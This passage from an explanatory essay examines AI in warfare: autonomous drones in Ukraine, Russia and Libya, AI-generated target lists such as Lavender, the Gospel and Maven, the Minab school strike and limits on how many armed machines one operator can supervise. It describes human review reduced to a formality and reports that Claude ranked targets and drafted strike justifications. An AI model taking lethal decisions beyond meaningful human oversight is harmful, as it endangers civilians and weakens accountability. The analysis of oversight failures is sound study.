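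That description includes both a human choice and software that ranks targets, and it isn't clear how often the software's choice mattered. The raid suited advance authorisation unusually well because the bombers were large, had a distinctive shape and stood in known places where few civilians go. A commander's judgement about a parked bomber is also likely to hold for hours. If the same software were used over a town, that judgement would be out of date within minutes.

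### Drones that choose their own targets

For some time, most observers held that neither Ukraine nor Russia used fully autonomous drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that AI performed particular functions, such as recognising and tracking targets, but typically did not find, select and engage a target independently. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached the same conclusion from more than a dozen interviews. Evidence of full autonomy has since grown stronger, though its quality varies widely.

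#### The V2U

The description of Russia's V2U as fully autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence. Such an assessment can establish what the drone is able to do, but not that it selected the target in a particular attack, because the crew may have given it one before launch. Ukraine is also at war with Russia, which is a good reason to look for a second source, though not to dismiss the assessment. As late as August 2026, news outlets could report no earlier deaths from Russian tests of drones that choose their own targets.

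#### Zaporizhzhia

The petrol-station attack of 6 July 2026, in which an AI-guided drone killed three people, is much better documented. Kramer (2026) investigated it for the New York Times, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence. The drones, a type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, each costing a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that hit the city was not encrypted, so experts could read the terrain pictures it used for navigation and the code that showed which kinds of object it had learned to attack.

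The missing antenna proves only that nobody could steer the drone at the end, since a simple missile that flies to coordinates does not need an antenna either. The code, which comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them, is more important evidence because it shows that the drone could recognise targets. The reporters photographed computers in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. This is good evidence that the drones could choose a target, and slightly weaker evidence of what this one was doing when it crashed.

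*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts consider the three deaths the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. However, The Insider reports that operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station and left the software to choose only which object to hit there, probably a propane tank. That amounts to authorising a type of target in advance within a very small area. The drone failed to get round a building and never reached a tank.

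The worse failure was arguably the person's decision to send an explosive drone to blow up gas tanks at a city petrol station. If the software had worked perfectly, the explosion might have killed more people. A pilot with orders to hit a petrol station might not have turned the drone away either.

Drones that fly without a radio link may also give people on the ground no warning, because many detectors work by picking up the signals between a drone and its pilot. Three days before the attack, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new drones might get past conventional drone detectors. This gives the attacker a reason to remove the operator even where the link would work.

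#### Ukrainian tests and makers' claims

Ukraine is working on similar weapons. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, described a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths from these tests. As a former minister, Fedorov has first-hand knowledge of the programme, but he also said he would like to work for a company developing this kind of technology, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm somewhat.

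A more dramatic claim has less evidence behind it. *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers* reports what a manufacturer named Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a 2024 test. The drones flew to an area near the front and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they were meant to find and attack targets without guidance. There was no video of what they attacked. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them.

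Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and rightly treats it as unconfirmed. Artillery, mines and ordinary drones were killing soldiers around Chasiv Yar every day, so two bodies in the search area are weak evidence of what killed them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz presents it as established that a swarm of ten drones killed two soldiers near Bakhmut, but this is probably the same event and no better supported. A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that his unit uses only tools that let a person choose the target.

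Accounts from units that use the drones are more informative than makers' claims, but they can be ambiguous. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade say that the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can pick out a target, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot, even under jamming. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone finishes an attack on a target somebody has marked, or that nobody marks a target at all.

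#### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The oldest of these disputes, over the Turkish Kargu-2, stems from the same ambiguity. In their 2021 account of attacks without a data link, the UN experts listed the Kargu-2 alongside ordinary remotely piloted drones used in the same fighting, and they did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating alone. Many news reports nevertheless presented the account as describing the first killing by an autonomous robot.

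A drone that needs no data connection may be choosing its own targets, or it may be following a vehicle that its operator marked before the link was lost. The person under attack cannot tell the difference. An investigator needs either a readable computer, like the one the Ukrainians say they found in Zaporizhzhia, or a log of what the operator did. No such evidence from Libya has become public. The manufacturer's statement that operators carry out the Kargu-2's strikes does not settle the question, because it describes how the company intends customers to use the drone. The Kargu-2 may have selected its own targets in Libya, but the published evidence does not show that it did.

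### Control through a cable

A drone can resist jamming without autonomy if its pilot controls it through a fibre-optic cable. The drone unrolls this thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video as light, which a radio jammer cannot affect. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that the cable can be many kilometres long and that 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's were guided this way in April 2026, but it gives no source for the percentages. If they are roughly right, pilots on both sides keep direct control of a large share of their drones despite the heaviest jamming of any war so far.

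The cable also lets the pilot see clearly until impact and steer away in the last few seconds, which terminal guidance does not. Like the drones over Zaporizhzhia, a fibre-optic drone emits no radio signal that could reveal it. Navies have used the same idea for decades, with heavy torpedoes that trail a wire back to the submarine because radio does not work under water.

A drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable can fly only as far as the cable reaches. A longer cable adds weight, leaving less capacity for explosives or batteries. The cable can catch on branches or wires, and it can snap if the pilot turns too sharply or doubles back over it. Enemy soldiers can sometimes spot it glinting in a field and follow it to the crew's hiding place. The drones in the June 2025 airfield raid could not have trailed cables from Ukraine, and a Harpy cannot trail one while circling for hours.

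Combining a cable with terminal guidance would cover some of the gaps. A drone could fly on its cable as long as possible and switch to terminal guidance if the cable breaks, provided the pilot has already marked a target. If the pilot hasn't marked one, the drone should drop onto the nearest empty ground. This rule would be stricter than Scharre's fail-safe, and the army would lose only one cheap drone by following it.

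The cable does not ease the shortage of people, because each fibre-optic drone needs a pilot's full attention from launch to impact. An army that uses 200,000 drones a month therefore has a strong reason to want weapons that need less attention.

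## Target lists produced by AI

In a large air campaign, staff may have to find and check hundreds of targets a day, and armies increasingly leave the finding to software. This software, called a decision-support system, proposes or ranks targets but does not fire. People still approve each target and release each weapon, so a human is usually said to be "in the loop" throughout. How much that person decides depends on what they can learn about each target before they have to move on to the next.

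### From raw data to a strike

The data for AI target lists comes from satellites, drones, radars, phone intercepts and years of intelligence reports. Two kinds of software search it. Detection software marks objects in images, such as a rocket launcher under trees, and scoring software rates how closely each person or building resembles known targets. The software ranks the results by importance, urgency or certainty, and everything above a cut-off goes on a list.

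An analyst reviews each entry. A commander, usually with a military lawyer's advice, then considers whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. After that, staff match the target to an aircraft or missile, a warhead and a time of attack, and the strike follows.

Somebody has to choose the cut-off, the score above which a building is listed, and the choice affects how reliable the list is. Suppose a program scores 100,000 buildings, of which 1,000 have a military use. With a high cut-off, it might list 500 of those and 25 ordinary buildings, so about 5% of the list is wrong. With a lower cut-off, it might list 900 military buildings and 600 ordinary ones, so 40% of the list is wrong. A commander who demands more targets from the same software therefore gets a less reliable list, and the reviewers have less time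 to check each entry.

Early mistakes also tend to go uncorrected in the later steps, because several people may approve a target without any of them checking what it is. If a building is described as a naval barracks, a lawyer will judge whether it is lawful to bomb a naval barracks, and the weapons staff will choose a warhead that can destroy one.

### How long a check takes

The average time available for each target is easy to work out:

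review time per target = reviewers × hours worked ÷ number of targets

In a hypothetical case, 20 reviewers each work 12 hours in a day, for a total of 240 hours. If the software proposes 1,000 targets that day, they have an average of 14.4 minutes for each target. If two people must check every target separately, each check can take an average of 7.2 minutes.

Whether 14.4 minutes is enough depends on what the check has to cover. The times below are also invented. Checking a difficult target could take days.

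| What the reviewer must establish | Where the answer can come from | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The target is what the list says it is | A source that the software did not use | 10 minutes |
| This is still true today | A recent picture, compared with older ones | 10 minutes |
| Who lives, works or studies there and nearby, and at what hours | Maps, public websites, observation | 15 minutes |
| The likely harm to civilians is not excessive | A damage estimate and a legal judgement | 10 minutes |

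At 45 minutes per target, the 20 reviewers can check 320 targets a day. Checking all 1,000 in a day would take 63 reviewers. If the 20 did it alone, they would have 14.4 minutes per target, which is enough time to confirm what the target is and start checking whether the information is current, but not to consider civilians.

Reviewers with a total of 240 hours to check 1,000 targets can divide their time unevenly. If they spend five minutes on each of 900 routine targets, they have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. This is sensible as long as they can tell which targets are doubtful, but an outdated entry for a building on a known military base looks routine.

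Pressure from superiors, automation bias and forms that the software has already filled in can all shorten a check further. But the pace is often a choice, because a commander with a list of buildings can usually decide to strike 300 a day instead of 1,000. Striking more slowly may give the enemy time to move people and equipment out, a real disadvantage that the commander can weigh.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

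The first detailed accounts of AI producing target lists on a large scale come from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. Most are by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who writes for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call.

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it generated 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. In November 2023, the military announced that it had struck more than 12,000 targets in 27 days, or about 440 a day. The military's website described the aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match can serve as confirmation if the reviewer identifies the target independently, but a reviewer who sees the recommendation first may only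 be repeating it.

Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham for an April 2024 article that Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. Commanders then allowed officers to treat its output much like an order, without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters.

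Twenty reviewers spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in a single shift of less than 11 hours. If they spent 14.4 minutes on each name, they would need 37 days.

Checking a person's sex can catch some errors. If the software had marked people at random, about half of them would be women, and the reviewer would stop those attacks. But the 20-second check would catch very few of the mistakes the officers described. Lavender marked police and civil-defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people who had taken over a militant's old phone.

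An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Lavender scored nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so wrongly marking only about one in 600 would produce that many errors. The 10% is a rough estimate. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 14% because of chance alone. The estimate also depends on what the staff counted as correct, and the officers said the military's definition of a Hamas operative changed over time.

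A strike could kill the wrong people even when the name on the list was correct. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family home. Officers told Abraham that hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and that sometimes the man had left by then and the bombing killed only his family.

Software also helped estimate civilian deaths. If half of a neighbourhood's residents had fled, it counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. Because families mostly stay or leave together, this average can be wrong for nearly every house even when it is accurate for the neighbourhood. If an officer may risk 20 civilian deaths and the software counts a household of 40 as 20, the estimate is within the limit even when all 40 are at home.

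#### What the military answered

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

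The Guardian later found a recording of a February 2023 lecture in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool for finding "dangerous people". The tool started with known members of a group, looked for others like them, and ranked the results. The unit had used it in the 2021 fighting. He also said that people make the decisions. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the denial that any such tool existed, though it does not show how carefully officers reviewed names after October 2023.

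The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. It also described how the military estimated civilian numbers from phone use across a neighbourhood. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but said it had acted lawfully. Abraham's account of looser limits and crude estimates therefore has independent support. The 20-second reviews and the 10% error rate still appear to rest only on the officers who spoke to him.

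Nobody has published an error rate for the strikes themselves. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health authorities had counted 53,000 deaths by then. The Israeli military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they cover every kind of attack and leave out fighters Israel could not name, so they can't be used to work out how many people died because of a mistake by Lavender.

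### Maven in exercises and in Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven's drone-video software and now combines many kinds of data in one display.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. She reported in 2024 that a targeting cell of about 20 people could be roughly as efficient as the one used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If all 20 people did nothing but review, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A targeting officer told Bloomberg the same year that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. At the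 faster rate, one officer would sign off 960 targets in a 12-hour shift.

These figures measure output. The organisers of an exercise know what they placed on the range, so they could also record how many wrong targets the staff approved, but neither account includes that number.

The system was used much more heavily in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into a common picture, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven also identified the unit best placed to hit each target and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions. One program thus contributed to detection, ranking and weapon assignment, with people giving approval between these steps.

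Air Force Times reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranked targets by strategic importance within Maven and drafted a legal justification for each strike. (Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over limits on the model's use.) A draft saves the lawyer some writing, but the lawyer then starts from an argument for the strike, based on the same data used to identify the target.

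American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He also said that the number of users had quadrupled and the AI's daily data consumption had increased eightfold.

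The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets, so outsiders cannot calculate how long they spent on each one. The daily count alone would also be misleading, because planners had prepared some of the targets before the war. Staff have plenty of time to check a target that stays on a list for years, but the first check becomes less reliable the longer nobody repeats it.

### The school in Minab

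On the war's first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission concluded that an American strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts are higher, such as the total of 182 that a CNN report carried by KEYT attributes to Iranian state media.

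The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but The New York Times (2026) reported that an American military inquiry had reached the preliminary conclusion by March that American forces were responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources also told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an error on the target list.

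#### Warnings that did not reach the decision

The information needed to correct the list existed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The analyst's note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that public sources showed a school there, and that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. It adds that reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare recent pictures with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

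CNN's sources weaken that excuse. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three of them said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Anyone who saw such an alert had reason to doubt the target. If the sources are right, software flagged the problem and people overrode it, which is the reverse of the usual worry about automation.

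Civilian-harm teams help to draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools, and advise commanders on how many civilians are near a target. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by 90%, and quotes an official as saying that Central Command had one such staff member left. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike.

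The missiles guided themselves to their coordinates. The F-15E crew over Serbia had a last look at the church through a camera, but nobody has reported that anyone had a similar view of the school.

#### What is known about AI's part

There is good evidence that the records were wrong before any AI used them. Several news organisations with separate sources reported this, and the preliminary inquiry supports it. Human staff had left the entry unchanged for years.

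The evidence that Maven passed the error on is weaker but substantial. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that building a target list now took minutes instead of hours. The Pentagon has not confirmed their account, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

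No published account shows that image-recognition software mistook the school in Iran for a military building. Early reports blamed Claude, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target. A person very likely gave the final approval, because the military's procedures require human approval. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that this was also his own assessment.

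It is also unknown whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Officers with the same database could have listed the same building by hand, as officers did in earlier wars. A slower process might have given someone a chance to look at a new picture, or officers might have copied the old entry anyway. The inquiry's findings could help settle this. KEYT reports that investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had still not released them by late October.

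Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so an outdated record is not in itself a legal excuse. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further, arguing that it would be hard to deny that the planners at least consciously accepted the risk to civilians. That conclusion depends on what particular people saw, and it fits an officer who dismissed an alert much better than one whose screen showed only a naval base.

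Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. On a day with 1,000 targets, even a prompt warning comes too late to stop most of the other strikes based on equally old records. The Foreign Policy In Focus article criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A pause would limit how often the same fault can kill, as the wait before each shot does with an air-defence battery.

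### Approval and control

Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The concern was that targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate what the software gives them. Minab was among the background topics at the hearing.

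The simplest way for an army to test whether human approval is a formality is to measure how often reviewers reject targets. Suppose a later audit finds that 10% of a list of 1,000 was wrong, and the reviewers rejected 20 entries. Even if every rejection was correct, they caught only 20 of the 100 wrong targets and approved the other 80. In general, the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch cannot exceed the share of the list they reject divided by the share that was wrong. A rejection rate far below the known error rate therefore shows that the approval is mostly a formality. A high rejection rate is only weak evidence that the review works, since reviewers may be rejecting valid targets.

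Perry World House similarly calls the protection offered by a human in the loop "a false sense of security". It also warns that insisting on manual control can make outcomes worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the Navy instructs the pilot to keep their hands off the stick, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle better than a person can. The pilot watches the sequence and remains responsible. The comparison works for parts of targeting such as calculating a missile's route, but less well for choosing targets, because everyone on deck can see whether a launch succeeded, while a strike on a wrongly chosen building may look successful for days.

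A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help when an analyst or informant can correct a mistake made by image-recognition software. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated military database did not use AI and would have confirmed the target. A second source must be recent and independent, which matters more than whether it uses AI. A program that compares new satellite pictures with old ones could meet both conditions.

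### What such systems could improve

The best argument for target-selection software is that intelligence agencies collect far more video and imagery than their analysts can watch. Even ARI, which wants stricter rules for lethal AI, accepts that machines can process this material at a speed and scale that no human team can match. A person who would otherwise spend the day searching drone footage could instead check who lives beside the target. Perry World House describes this as the ideal division of labour, with people freed for larger questions such as compliance with the laws of war. But if commanders use the time saved to approve more targets, reviewers will have no more time for these questions than before.

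Software can also check more sources than a hurried analyst. A program that searched every connected database for the coordinates in Minab might have found the old note about the site, and one that monitored satellite images might have flagged the new walls. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of such changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

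Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases, so a person has to do that. A flag also helps only if someone acts on it. If CNN's sources are right, officials ignored alerts before the strike, and more alerts may just give busy staff more to dismiss. A stricter design would block a target from going forward until someone had recorded the date of a new image and what it showed.

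Faster estimates of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) could also be useful. An estimate combines the effects of a warhead with the number of people likely to be in range. Staff who need half an hour for each estimate will probably accept the first plan that falls within the limits, but with software that takes a minute, they can compare several warheads, directions of attack and times of day. Choosing the right time of day can protect even people the planners do not know about. The pupils in Minab would have survived if the supposed barracks had been struck at two in the morning, although a family is more likely to be at home when a house is attacked at night. None of this helps if the population figures are as crude as those officers described in Gaza.

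Evidence that these systems have reduced errors in practice is hard to find. ARI calls Maven the clearest example of automated target recognition improving accuracy, but gives no figures, and the only study it cites in that passage dates from 2016, the year before Maven began. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Somalia, where the American military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used it is classified and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

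Shabibi also describes a case in which the software probably identified an object correctly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, better detection led to the deaths of two farm workers because nobody established who was in the vehicle.

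No army appears to have published a fair test of whether a system reduces such errors, although a test would be cheap compared with the system itself. Staff could plant mistakes in a practice list, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, and give the list to one team that uses the software and another that does not. They could then count how many planted errors each team approved and how many valid targets it rejected. Giving reviewers either 15 minutes or one minute per target would also show how review time affects the results.

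## One operator directing many armed machines

How many armed machines one person can direct depends on how often each machine needs attention, and for how long. While an operator with several drones in flight studies what one has found, the others keep finding things and draining their batteries. The operator therefore has less freedom to postpone a decision than staff at a headquarters, who can put a doubtful target aside and come back to it the next day.

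### Fan-out

Roboticists call the number of robots one operator can direct at once fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

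fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can search alone for 300 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, one operator can handle 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11 drones. While the first drone searches, the operator can attend to the ten others for 30 seconds each, then return to the first just as it needs help. A car needs its driver almost constantly, so its neglect time is close to zero and one person cannot drive two at once.

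Real operators manage fewer machines than the formula predicts, partly because they return to each one sooner than they need to. Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated search robots, and their first estimates of neglect time were too high. Users turned robots round when they saw a dead end coming, and trusted them only with short errands. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can, and finds that the two most common formulas overestimate fan-out. If the operator in the example checks each drone every 120 seconds instead of every 300, the predicted number of drones drops from 11 to 5.

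Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer with each added robot, and a better control panel may do little to shorten them.

Drones also wait for the operator's attention. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds this waiting time to the interaction time before dividing. If each drone in the example waits 60 seconds on average, the estimate becomes 300 ÷ (30 + 60) + 1, or about 4 drones.

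In one experiment, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each directed four simulated drones attacking air defences. Counting the time drones spent waiting for their operator cut the estimated number of drones one person could direct by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting happened because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them, and much less because they were busy with another drone. The estimate fell by 36% even when the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

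The operators who struggled most had software that warned of busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version of the software, so the versions' ranking could easily be due to chance.

### When every find needs a decision

Fan-out was designed for robots that need directions, and a lethal decision takes longer than giving directions. Suppose each armed drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, and a proper check takes two. Five drones then produce ten minutes of checking every ten minutes, which fills the operator's whole time. (The fan-out formula would give six, because it assumes that a drone stops searching while the operator deals with it.)

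Five is already too many, because finds do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

average wait = check time × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

Load is the share of the operator's time that the checks take up.

| Drones | Load | Average wait before the check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40 seconds |
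| 3 | 60% | 1.5 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 100% | Keeps growing |

With three drones, the operator takes an average of three and a half minutes to reach a decision after a drone finds a target. With four, the average is six minutes, and a vehicle that stays in the open for five will often be gone. Three is also the most drones the operator can direct without being busy more than 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse above that level.

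The limit is on how many decisions one person can make, so the number of drones matters only because more drones find more possible targets. If each drone finds one every five hours, 100 drones will find 20 an hour, which take 40 minutes to check at two minutes each. One person could just about manage 100 drones over an empty sea, but not over a city.

#### What gives way

In the original example, ten drones produce 60 finds an hour, but the operator has time to check only 30 properly. The operator could halve the time spent on each check. As with target lists at headquarters, the operator may then identify the vehicle without looking at who is standing near it.

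The operator can also approve finds in groups. If 5% of finds are wrong, a group of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake. Grouping is reasonable when a single check covers everything in the group, as with ten lorries in one military convoy. It is much riskier when ten drones have found ten unrelated things and the operator sees them as dots on a map.

The operator can also keep to two-minute checks and leave half of what the drones find unexamined. If the drones need approval to attack, those 30 targets an hour escape. If the drones attack unless somebody stops them, they attack all 30, and at the same 5% error rate, an average of 1.5 of those attacks an hour are mistakes.

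An army can avoid all three by adding people. Three operators could check everything from ten drones, and each would be busy just under 70% of the time. Adding people would not help a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles, because extra people do not make a single decision faster. When an army puts one person in charge of ten armed drones and then finds approval impossible, the shortage of time is largely a result of its own staffing.

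### DARPA's swarm exercises

The best field data on one person directing many robots comes from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns on US Army bases. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that a single human can.

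The commander stood in a room out of sight of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software picked suitable robots nearby and planned their routes, so the commander did not have to steer them. Adams compares the job to that of a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University, where she works.

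The researchers measured the commander's workload by recording heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and the noise in the room. An algorithm combined these into a score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 scores (3.1%, though the paper gives 3.2%) reached that level.

The commander was sometimes overloaded, which the average doesn't show. On the day important visitors came, the commander had to get every vehicle moving at once and keep them moving. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the scores showed overload. Vehicles blocked one another at the launch site, and the commander had to issue new orders to free them. That shift eventually involved 103 different vehicles, at least 12 of them simulated.

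The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and few vehicles were moving. Another time, the vehicles' reported positions were at least 30 seconds out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander said. The same commander felt close to the limit when picking vehicles one by one because the software could not be trusted to choose them. A swarm that is easy to direct when everything works can therefore overload its commander when something breaks, and in a war that is also when mistakes are most likely.

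A second commander helped only partly. On the final shift, two people split the team's half of the town. One felt that this lowered the workload, and that person's measurements showed no overload. The other, whose workload the researchers did not measure, felt busier because the two had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

These results are encouraging about moving robots around, but they provide little evidence about deciding whom to attack. The enemies, civilians and bombs in the town were printed tags, similar to QR codes. When a robot's camera read a tag, a table identified what it stood for and triggered the robot's response, so nobody had to judge whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a spade. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could raise the workload, and that even a few live video feeds probably would. In earlier exercises, the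 video was of little use outdoors because its quality was poor and the connection was unreliable.

The workload measurements also have limitations. Both commanders had helped develop the system, so they knew it far better than an ordinary soldier would. Checking a possible target is mostly visual work, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in the visual part of the workload with an average from a model of a different task. Workload scores also don't measure how many wrong targets the commanders would have approved.

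### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

The US Air Force plans to use drones, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, as wingmen for its fighter pilots. Slides from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center describe them as "battle managed" in teams and "not flown". The person in charge gives a drone a goal and monitors it, much as the OFFSET commanders did.

DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* reports on a briefing, apparently from late 2022, at which Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel said that a person would have to consent before a drone released a weapon. He imagined an airman going through the possible targets with an order like "live, live, die". At the same briefing, Major General Scott Jobe described a human "on the loop", and then one "in or on the loop". Those are different arrangements, but he also compared the drone to an extension of the pilot's own weapons bay, which suggests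 he meant that a human would approve the release of weapons.

In Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes collaborative combat aircraft from concept to combat readiness*, panellists say that operators confirm a target is hostile and authorise the weapon, and that software in test flights must request permission. One attributed this to Directive 3000.09, but the directive has no such rule. The Air Force could therefore drop the practice without violating the directive, though a drone that chose its own targets might need extra senior review.

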